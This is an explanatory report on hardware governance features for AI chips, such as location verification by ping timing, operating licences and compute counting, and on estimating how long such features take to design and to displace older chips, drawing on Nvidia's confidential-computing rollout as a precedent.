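# Lead-Time and Cost Estimates for Governance Features in AI Chips

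## Governance features for AI chips and why their timing matters

A governance feature is a function in or attached to an AI chip that lets an outside party verify or limit the chip's location or use. The outside party could be an export-control agency, an auditor or a foreign government that has signed the same treaty. Governments are interested in these chips because training the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of them, and because chips, unlike algorithms or datasets, are physical objects that nobody can copy. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions but has had few ways to find out who holds a chip once it has left the country.

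*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported smuggling case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China. Several proposed features would make such smuggling harder. Many of the proposals come with an estimate of lead time, which is the time from a stated starting event, such as a chip maker's decision to begin work, to a stated degree of deployment.

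### The chips and the firms behind them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for AI computation. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes graphics processing units (GPUs), which run many mathematical operations in parallel, from more specialised designs such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Nvidia dominates GPUs, and IAPS put its 2024 market share at 80 to 95 per cent, excluding TPUs because Google rented them out rather than selling them.

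Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. It sends the finished design to a factory, usually one belonging to TSMC in Taiwan, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The factory prints the circuit onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, with lithography machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. A packaging plant then cuts the wafers into individual chips, tests them and mounts each one beside its memory.

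*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes by which AI chips reach customers. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others go through resellers, which a few large distributors supply. The resellers are numerous, often small, and spread around the world. Cloud companies and AI developers then run the chips in data centres.

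Few firms work at the top of this chain because the work is so hard. Designers employ tens of thousands of people, and fabrication takes hundreds of steps in which a small defect can ruin a chip. This concentration matters for governance because a feature that Nvidia adds to a design goes into every copy, while a rule about resale has to reach many traders in many jurisdictions. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) adds that only a handful of allied countries would need to coordinate. That advantage may not last, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started chip design projects (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025), and each new designer is another firm that would have to build the features in.

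### How a chip proves what it is

Most of the proposals reuse security technology that already exists in phones, laptops and servers. This technology is based on digital signatures. A device signs a message with a secret number called its private key. Only a holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip itself, and it normally must carry its maker's signature. Secure boot enforces this by checking the signature when the chip powers on and preventing it from starting if the check fails. Many personal computers use secure boot, and the iPhone relies on related hardware to block unauthorised applications.

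With attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it is running, and a distant party checks the signature. Google uses hardware of this kind to confirm that chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and many video games use it to catch cheats. Attestation could also help export inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with the makers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped. Inspectors could detect such a dummy by asking it to sign a challenge, which it could not do without the real chip's key.

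A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It can also provide evidence of what it has run. An auditor could test an AI model inside one and get a trustworthy result without seeing the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it up and what its developer most wants to protect.

Engineers designed most of this to protect a chip's owner from outsiders. In governance, the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. If the owner can extract the private key and load it onto a second device, that device can impersonate the first from anywhere. To counter this threat, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that GPUs be identified by physical quirks of the hardware instead of by keys, but they have so far tested this only at small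 scale.

Physical protection comes in two main kinds. A tamper-evident chip keeps lasting traces of an attack that an inspector can find, like the broken foil seal on an opened medicine bottle, but it does not stop the attack. A tamper-responsive chip (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") reacts by itself. If someone drills into the enclosure, for example, sensors detect the intrusion and the device erases its keys. Some commercial hardware security modules, devices that guard cryptographic keys, already do this.

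The choice between tamper-evident and tamper-responsive protection depends on the attacker. CNAS classifies attackers by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught. Evidence of tampering deters a company that fears exposure, provided inspectors visit, but it does little against a state that no longer cares about being caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure doesn't need inspectors to visit, but a false alarm can disable a healthy chip, and in a cluster of thousands even a low rate of false alarms would interrupt work. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that tamper-evident protection is the right standard for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspections, but the strength of that argument depends on how much access inspectors have.

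### Location verification

Researchers usually estimate costs for three features, the simplest of which checks roughly where a chip is. The favoured method times a signal, or ping, between the chip and a landmark server at a known place. Satellite positioning works poorly because data-centre walls block the signal and because the signal can be faked. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites an attack that did this with about $200 of equipment.

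The landmark sends the chip a fresh random challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which comes to 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and return, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away. A round trip of 25 milliseconds gives a radius of 2,500 km, which includes part of southern China, so the chip could be there. With several landmark servers, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

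The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance because network conditions can only delay the signal. Cables bend, routers queue packets, and packets take detours. IAPS traced one packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. An owner who deliberately slows the replies only enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that if a chip could be almost anywhere on Earth, that is itself a reason to investigate.

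The main danger is that someone speeds the replies up. A private fibre line avoids congestion, so it can defeat a system calibrated to normal internet delays, though it cannot beat the limit above. A radio or satellite link can beat that limit because its signals travel at close to 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator could use that figure instead, and the 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out mainland China. But after testing this stricter rule on real ping times, IAPS thought that chips in their declared locations might fail to prove where they were in more than half of cases, unless someone found a better way to calibrate the landmarks.

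*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether round-trip times on a live network can be used to check a machine's location. The times measured for one machine ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations around the world and were consistent with the true site. That is precise enough to catch many false claims about which country a machine is in, but much too coarse to identify the building.

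The method also needs a chip that is switched on and connected, so it can't locate chips during shipping or storage. It only reports location, whereas geofencing disables a chip outside an approved area. Geofencing is a separate and more contentious step because whoever can switch chips off remotely becomes a target for attack, a concern Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress raises in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Location verification is the feature closest to use. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would require it for exported AI chips, and Nvidia offers a form of it in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring customers' GPUs.

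### Operating licences and checks on computation

An operating licence is a digital permit that a chip needs in order to run and that its owner must keep renewing. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock functions on its processors. O'Gara and colleagues break the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The regulator or chipmaker signs a licence for a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change, and the meter starts counting the work done, perhaps in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip.

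Each licence names one device, so it will not work on another, and each has a higher serial number than the last, so the chip can reject old ones. The remaining way to cheat is to physically attack the meter or the throttle. The advantage of licensing is that nobody has to find a smuggled chip, because it stops working when its licence expires.

The third feature verifies what a chip has computed. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but Ansari finds that regulators still rely on those developers to report the number. A chip could count its own operations and sign the total. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, already has suitable counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so their counts are easy to doubt.

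Counting is also easier than establishing what the work was, and a regulator may need to know whether it was AI training at all. Software classifiers have recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperating data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise the work. Proving something about the model or its training data is harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, outlines a scheme in which the operator declares what each job is and the hardware is used to verify the declaration. The paper also notes that an operator could get around the scheme by mixing in chips that lack the feature and letting them pass data without logging it. A check on computation is therefore of little use unless the verifier also knows which chips are in the cluster.

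Some designers would put all of these functions in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the flexHEG, which pairs an accelerator with a separate guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure.

### Why the date of arrival matters

A chip keeps the hardware it left the factory with. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years, and breakdowns rarely force an earlier replacement. Avellar and Grunewald cite a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The installed base, meaning all the accelerators in use at a given time, therefore turns over mainly when owners choose to upgrade. It is also growing. IAPS estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, three times as many as the year before.

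Suppose makers ship 1 million chips in one year, 2 million in the next and 4 million in the third, no chips are retired, and every chip shipped from the fourth year on has a new hardware feature. If makers ship 8 million chips in the fourth year, 8 in 15 chips, a little over half, will have the feature by the end of that year. If the boom ends and they ship only 2 million, the share will be 2 in 9. It would have been 6 in 9 if the feature had arrived one year earlier. A delay lowers the share most when it spans the peak of a build-out, and nobody knows in advance when the peak will come.

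There are two reasons not to overstate the loss. First, old chips matter less as new ones improve. At the pace IAPS cites, with performance doubling every 28 months, a three-year-old chip does about two-fifths of the work of a new one. Second, although features that need new silicon can't be added to installed chips, those that need only new software or firmware can, which is why O'Gara and colleagues rate retrofits so highly.

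Ansari adds that timing also matters politically, because hardware rules are workable while a few firms in a few countries make the chips. He expects that opportunity to shrink during the years it would take to develop the harder features. CNAS concludes that makers should build the features early and leave them dormant until a law or treaty calls for them, but it also warns that rushing untested features into chips could force a bad trade-off between security and usability.

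Published estimates of the dates and costs come mainly from CNAS, IAPS, RAND and the flexHEG team. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) works on chips and export controls more broadly. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the first CNAS report and the IAPS paper on location, and James Petrie worked on both the flexHEG design and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues. When two of the estimates agree, shared authors may be part of the reason.

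## What a lead time measures

A lead time runs from a starting event to a finishing event. Each author chooses both, and either choice can change the estimate by years. The lead time might start when a funder awards a research grant, a legislature passes a law, or a chip maker assigns engineers to the feature. It might end when a prototype works, the first product goes on sale, every new chip has the feature, or most of the computing power in use has it.

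In a hypothetical example, a foundation funds research on a feature in January 2027, a legislature makes the feature compulsory in January 2028, and a chip maker begins work on it in January 2029. The maker has a prototype in January 2030, sells the first product in January 2031 and puts the feature in every new chip from January 2032. If the world's computing power grows 2.5 times a year, about nine-tenths of it will have the feature by July 2034. The table gives the lead time in years between each pair of start and end points.

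| Clock starts | Prototype | First product | All new chips | Nine-tenths of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Law | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Maker begins work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |

All twelve figures describe the same project, so someone could truthfully say it takes one year or seven and a half. Two published figures are comparable only if they start and end at the same points in a project, or if someone can estimate the missing stages and add them. For example, CNAS's estimate of 18 months to 4 years for tamper protection covers development, so it isn't directly comparable to a figure that runs until old chips have dropped out of use.

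The first product with a new feature can ship more than a year before all new chips have it, because older models stay on sale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, against 215,000 of the older A100. At the end of 2023, it was still selling 15,000 A100s a quarter, against 422,000 H100s and H200s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes another changeover in 2025, when the Blackwell generation largely replaced the H100 and H200 in Nvidia's sales.

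Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. The delay is short compared with the other stages, but it matters when an estimate is in months.

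### The stages as a sum

For a feature that needs new silicon, the simplest model is a sum of three stages:

lead time = decision + design and manufacture + displacement

The decision stage ends when a chipmaker commits to the work, whether by choice or because a law requires it. Design and manufacture then run until the feature is in new chips. Displacement is the time it takes for chips without the feature to become unimportant by some stated measure, such as falling to a tenth of all computing power.

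Adding the lengths of the stages gives the correct lead time only if each stage starts after the previous one ends, and some stages can overlap. A maker can design a feature while legislators are still debating it, which is roughly what CNAS recommends. Displacement can also overlap with design, because makers move at different speeds. If Nvidia ships the feature two years before Google does, Nvidia's new chips start to reduce the old chips' share of the total stock while Google's engineers are still working on theirs. The only fixed order is that displacement cannot begin until the first chips with the feature leave the factory.

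Some features have almost no displacement stage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways to add flexHEG functions to an accelerator: build them into the chip or its circuit board, attach separate hardware to existing accelerators, change the firmware, or change only the software. Owners can apply the last three to chips they already have. Someone still has to make and install the parts for a retrofit, but nobody has to wait for the old chips to go out of use.

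### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne estimate the lead time for flexHEG hardware built into the accelerator. They count from when the chip maker begins active work, so the total excludes the decision stage. They allow 1 to 4 years for adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a maker began in December 2026, the older generation would stop being useful for frontier work between about August 2030 and late 2034.

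The two parts are not equally well supported. Petrie and Aarne call the 1 to 4 years a rough estimate, and they have little to base it on, since Nvidia does not publish its engineering timelines. They mention only that, according to some sources, a major change of architecture takes three years from design to rollout. Because the stage covers all the leading makers, it lasts as long as the slowest one takes. The 2.7 to 3.9 years come from Epoch AI's data on the computing power of Nvidia's chips, and Petrie and Aarne count them from the launch of the new generation.

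In the same paper, Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that it can go into the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. This target covers only design and manufacture, while the sum above also includes the time until older chips drop out of frontier use. A maker that had begun in April 2025, when the paper came out, would have finished design and manufacture between April 2026 and April 2029, and the older chips would have dropped out of frontier use between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Over most of the first of these ranges, the integrated design misses the 2027 target, which helps to explain why Petrie and Aarne give so much attention to retrofits.

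Petrie and Aarne attach no probabilities to either part of the estimate, so the total range of 3.7 to 7.9 years is not a confidence interval, and the chance that the true figure falls inside it is unknown. The total would reach its extremes only if both stages went very well or both went very badly. If every value in each range were equally likely and the two stages were independent, the total would fall between 4.3 and 7.3 years 90% of the time.

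That narrower range would imply too much certainty, because the stages may well be linked. A slump in demand could lead makers to postpone new designs and would also slow the displacement of old chips. The actual lead time could also fall outside either range. Petrie and Aarne point out that slower growth in computing power would lengthen the displacement stage, and they doubt that growth can stay exponential after 2030, when AI would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

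### How fast new chips displace old ones

The displacement stage is the one part of the sum that can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Let C be the total computing power in place on the day every new chip begins to carry the feature. Suppose the total grows by a factor g each year and no owner retires a chip. After t years the total is C × g<sup>t</sup>, and the old chips still supply C of it. Therefore:

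share without the feature = C ÷ (C × g<sup>t</sup>) = g<sup>−t</sup>

Epoch AI has published two long-run values for g. The computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, while the total for all major chip designers has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The second period includes the rush for chips that followed the release of ChatGPT.

| Years after every new chip has the feature | Share without it, g = 2.3 | Share without it, g = 3.3 |
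|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% |

Ignoring retirements makes little difference while growth is this fast. If owners scrapped a tenth of the old chips every year and the total still grew 2.3 times a year, the old chips' share after three years would be 6 per cent instead of 8. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales data for the same reason, noting that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever.

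The assumption that every new chip has the feature causes a larger error. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, first appears in Epoch AI's series on Nvidia's installed base at the start of 2023. With g at 2.3, the formula predicts that older generations will make up 43 per cent of the installed base after one year and 19 per cent after two. In Epoch's data, they made up 68 per cent at the end of 2023 and 23 per cent at the end of 2024. A100s were still selling in 2023, and the installed base grew by a factor of only about 1.7 that year, then 2.7 the next.

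Petrie and Aarne's estimate puts no percentage on "no longer useful", but the growth rate can suggest one. If total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, old chips' share of it falls to about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and about 4 per cent after 3.9. These figures closely match the history of Volta, Nvidia's main generation before Ampere (the generation of the A100). Volta supplied 11 per cent of the computing power 2.75 years after Ampere first appears in Epoch AI's series, and 4 per cent a year later. So their estimate seems to end when old chips supply between about 11 and 4 per cent of the total.

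Epoch AI's own summary of the data says an older generation takes around four years to fall below half of the total. This sounds much slower than Petrie and Aarne's figure because Epoch AI counts from the older generation's introduction, while Petrie and Aarne count from the launch of its successor. Ampere appeared in the spring of 2020 and fell below half early in 2024, about a year after Hopper entered the series.

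### What the latest growth figures imply

The newest figure is for sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares this with roughly sixfold growth in 2023, and adds that the signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

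Sales growth cannot be used as g in the formula, because g is the growth of the total stock. The two rates converge only if sales grow steadily for several years. After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year had been sold that year. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 in 2026, they will equal 1.67 times the stock at the start of the year, and the stock will grow by a factor of 2.67. If sales grow at the same rate in 2027, the stock will grow by a factor of 2.56.

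A value of about 2.6 is therefore reasonable for the next few years, as long as the boom lasts. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* also reports 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. The share without the feature would then be 38 per cent after one year, 15 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. That share would fall to the thresholds implied by Petrie and Aarne's estimate in about 2.4 to 3.4 years, which would lower their total slightly, to between 3.4 and 7.4 years. Most of the uncertainty is in how long makers need to change their designs, and better sales data will not reduce it.

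The answer also depends on what one counts. Li's larger figure, 4.6, is for the capacity to run AI agents, which has improved faster than raw arithmetic speed. If the stock grew at that rate, chips without the feature would hold only 22 per cent of the capacity after one year. Old chips remain a large share for longer if one counts chips instead of capacity, because each new chip does more work than the one it follows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom produces for Google and ships doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent. An inspectorate that has to visit machines in person should plan around the number of chips.

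Frontier developers replace their fleets faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. At that rate, the chips a developer has today will supply a quarter of its computing power after one year and about 6 per cent after two. A finish defined by frontier use could therefore arrive well before one defined by the world total. But the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the earlier finish would leave out most of the world's computing power.

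A shortage of new chips can also give owners a reason to keep old ones running, because it raises rental prices. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because supply was tight.

Old chips' share of computing power can fall without their number falling. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, Ampere's share of Nvidia's computing power fell from 87 to 21 per cent, but Ampere's total computing power rose slightly, from 7.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 8.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The same will be true of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. If every chip sold after that date carried a governance feature, chips without it would make up about 6 per cent of the total by the end of 2028, but they would still have nearly 12 times the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

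How much old chips matter depends on the rule. If regulators care only about the largest training runs of the day, old chips lose importance as those runs grow. But a fixed threshold, such as the European Union's 10<sup>25</sup> operations, will be no harder to reach with old chips in 2028 than it is now, so a verifier who wants to catch every run above it has to track, retrofit or buy back the old chips.

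### Dormant features and single makers

A chipmaker can put a feature in every chip before the feature is usable. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which runs work inside a trusted execution environment, was only partly usable when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Nvidia had released an early-access version that worked on a single server with an AMD or Intel processor, but not yet across several servers or with Nvidia's own Grace processors. An auditor could not have relied on it for frontier training, the most important work to audit, because that uses thousands of chips at once.

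It is better to end a lead time on the day an outside party can use the feature than on the day every new chip has the hardware, because the earlier date would count a dormant feature as deployed. The earlier date is still worth reporting as a milestone, because having the hardware in place shortens the later steps. If makers shipped a dormant feature in every new chip for the three years before a law took effect, and the stock of computing power grew 2.6 times a year, about 94 per cent of that stock would have the hardware when the law took effect. The lead time measured from the law would then include only the time needed to distribute updates and keys and get owners to install them, while the lead time measured from the start of the maker's work would also include the design time and the three years of waiting.

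When only one maker adopts a feature, the formula needs another term. If a fraction f of all new computing power has the feature, then:

share without the feature = 1 − f × (1 − g<sup>−t</sup>)

Nvidia's chips make up just over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. If Nvidia alone adopts the feature and supplies 60 per cent of new computing power, with g at 2.6, the share of total computing power without the feature is 63 per cent after one year, 49 per cent after two and 43 per cent after three, and it never falls below 40 per cent. For a treaty that covers all AI computation, the lead time to nine-tenths of computing power would therefore be infinite. An export-control agency that wants to trace smuggled Nvidia chips needs to count only Nvidia's computing power, of which 6 per cent would lack the feature after three years.

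Averaging across countries raises the same problem. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so a worldwide average mostly describes American data centres. New chips displace old ones only in the places they reach. In countries that export controls cut off from the newest Nvidia chips, the share of chips without the feature could stay high for as long as the controls work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that retrofits may matter most in those countries.

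## The chip design cycle and how long past security features took

Most of the uncertainty in Petrie and Aarne's estimate comes from the 1 to 4 years they allow for adding a feature to all the leading accelerator designs. Two kinds of evidence help to judge that range: the chip design cycle, which limits when engineers can add a new part, and earlier security features, which give a rough idea of how long the work takes in practice.

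### From architecture to volume production

A chip project starts with its architecture. Engineers set targets for speed, power and cost, and decide what the chip's main blocks will be and how they will connect. They also choose a factory process early, because each process has its own design rules, supplied by the factory, and a chip designed for one process can't be made on another without changes to the design.

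The next stage is logic design, in which engineers describe in code what each block does. They write some blocks themselves and license others from vendors. Verification overlaps with this work. Engineers simulate the design, scan the code for errors and prove parts of the logic correct. Security blocks need a lot of verification because attackers look for unusual cases that ordinary users never encounter. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that the OpenTitan project, which developed an open-source security chip, runs more than 40,000 tests a night, covering over 90 per cent of the code and of the planned functions.

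In physical layout, software turns the logic into a map of transistors and wires. Engineers adjust the map until signals arrive on time and no area draws too much power. The designers then send the finished files to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, said in 2021 that an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, and that packaging and testing can add about six more. At that pace, the first finished chips arrive about five to six months after tape-out, though a factory can rush a small batch. Engineers then run real software on the chips and look for faults that the simulations missed. If the faults are serious, the designers correct the masks and the factory makes another batch.

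Volume production then grows as fast as the scarcest input allows. For AI chips at the end of 2025, that was probably high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Chip makers rarely publish how long each design step takes, and the steps overlap, so the best public figures are for whole projects. IAPS talked to people familiar with the process and concluded that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes at least a year, and longer if the designers start from scratch. Google has said it designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. That chip was simpler than current accelerators because it only ran models that had already been trained, and it used an older manufacturing process.

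Google deployed its next three TPUs at intervals of 27, 15 and 15 months. IAPS warns against reading these as design times, since one project may have begun before the previous one ended. Petrie and Aarne report that a major architectural change at Nvidia takes three years from design to rollout. If manufacturing the first chips takes six months of that, about two and a half years remain for design, testing, corrections and the start of volume production.

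### Where a security block can still enter

Designers can add almost any feature while the chip's architecture is still open, and they have to add some features at that stage. For example, a guarantee processor that inspects all the data entering and leaving an accelerator has to sit on the data path, and moving that path later would disturb much of the chip.

During logic design, engineers can still add a self-contained block if the chip has space and power to spare. Using a ready-made block saves design work, but engineers still have to connect it to the chip's start-up sequence, give it somewhere to store keys and firmware, and test the combination. The production line may also need changes. Nvidia burns a unique private key into tiny fuses in every H100 during manufacture, and its certificate authority then certifies the matching public key, as Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains.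 A chipmaker that has never done this needs a secure way to create millions of keys.

Adding a block during verification forces engineers to repeat tests on everything it interacts with. By the physical layout stage, the chip usually has no room for a new block unless the designers reserved some. A late addition can delay tape-out for the whole product, and few chipmakers would accept that delay for a feature their customers had not asked for.

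Factories form a chip's transistors first and then add layers of metal wiring on top. After tape-out, designers can therefore fix some faults by changing only the wiring masks, and the factory can apply the fix to wafers it has set aside with their transistors already in place. Such a change can reroute a bad connection or use a few spare transistors left in the design. A new processor needs new transistors, which require new masks for the lower layers and another full trip through the factory. This takes at least another five or six months at normal speed, plus time for redesign and testing.

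Nvidia made a late correction to one leading chip, its Blackwell GPU. In May 2024 it told investors that production shipments would start that quarter and increase in the next, which ran from August to October. In August it said that it had changed a mask for the GPU to improve the yield, the share of chips that work, and that it now expected the increase to begin in the quarter from November to January. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that this was entirely Nvidia's fault.

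A correction that did not change the chip's function delayed the production ramp by about one quarter, even though the company had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Adding a security block at the same point would have taken considerably longer. A maker that misses the deadline for adding a feature to one chip will usually save it for a later chip.

### Yearly products and three-year designs

How long the maker has to wait depends on how often it starts a new design. Nvidia used to release a new data-centre architecture about every two years. Nvidia (2022) presented Hopper as the successor to Ampere, launched two years earlier. In 2024 the company said it would move to a yearly schedule. It released Blackwell that year, an improved version called Blackwell Ultra in 2025, and Rubin in 2026. In March 2025 it showed customers a roadmap with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another architecture, Feynman,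 in 2028.

Nvidia can keep to its yearly release schedule even if each chip takes more than a year to design, because the designs can overlap. If a design takes three years, three are in progress at any time. When a new chip goes on sale, the next is probably close to tape-out or past it, and the one after that may already have a settled architecture.

Suppose that every chip design takes 36 months from start to rollout, that a feature needing deep changes must be ready by month 9, and that a self-contained block can be added as late as month 18. Under these assumptions, the table shows how many months pass between a governance feature being ready for designers to adopt and the first chip with it going on sale.

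| Type of feature | A new design every year | A new design every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Needs deep changes (deadline in month 9) | 27 to 39 | 27 to 51 |
| Self-contained block (deadline in month 18) | 18 to 30 | 18 to 42 |

The shorter figure in each cell is for a feature that just makes the deadline, and the longer one is for a feature that just misses it. Launching more often shortens the wait for the next deadline but doesn't change the time from the deadline to the sale.

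For deep changes, the two-year column may still fit Nvidia better. Nvidia unveiled its last three new architectures in March 2022, March 2024 and January 2026, or roughly one every two years. Blackwell Ultra, which came between the last two, was a revision of Blackwell. If such "Ultra" chips keep most of the existing design, they may have room for a self-contained block but are poorly suited to changes that reroute the chip's data.

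All but the longest of these waits fit within Petrie and Aarne's range of 1 to 4 years, but they suggest that the low end is optimistic for new silicon. A feature could reach customers in one year only if it were in a design already close to tape-out or were small enough to add in a revision.

### Nvidia's confidential computing

The closest precedent for a governance feature in a leading accelerator is Nvidia's confidential computing, which Nvidia announced in March 2022 as part of Hopper. CRN's *Nvidia GTC* reported that Hopper was the first GPU to offer it. Nvidia also said then that the Hopper-based H100 was already in production and would be available from the third quarter. The hardware for the feature must therefore have been in the design at tape-out, some months before the announcement.

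The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but buyers could not yet use its confidential computing feature because the necessary software had not been released. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2024) dates the first early-access version to 25 July 2023 and the general-availability version to 22 February 2024. Nvidia announced general availability in April 2024, 25 months after unveiling the feature and about a year and a half after the chip went on sale.

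One reason for the gap is that Nvidia could not finish the feature alone. The protected environment starts in the server's main processor, so it needed recent AMD or Intel chips with matching security functions. It also needed support from the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. At the 2024 release, the supported versions of Ubuntu Linux still relied on kernels that AMD's and Intel's engineers had modified separately. A governance feature that depends on the rest of the server would require similar coordination.

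The 2024 release also covered only one GPU at a time, so it was of little use for large models, which don't fit on one GPU. The operator assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the operator cannot read. Data passes between the GPU and the virtual machine through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory where the data stays encrypted.

In April 2025 Nvidia extended the feature to servers with eight H100s or H200s. All eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them belong to one virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Nvidia left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed, so anyone who could tap those links inside the server could in principle read it.

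Petrie and Aarne's description, published that same month, correctly stated the limit to single servers, but the single-GPU version had left early access a year earlier.

Nvidia (2025) listed the feature's single-GPU mode as generally available on Blackwell's B200 in August 2025, about 17 months after unveiling Blackwell. Hopper took 25 months to reach the same point. The same notes include firmware for the H800 and H20, versions of Hopper that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so a feature in a common design can also end up in export models.

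Blackwell servers gained a multi-GPU mode later. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container system, which packages protected workloads for data centres, list this mode for the B200. By July 2026 the protection could cover up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs and encrypt the links between them, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. That closed the gap in the Hopper version more than four years after the first announcement.

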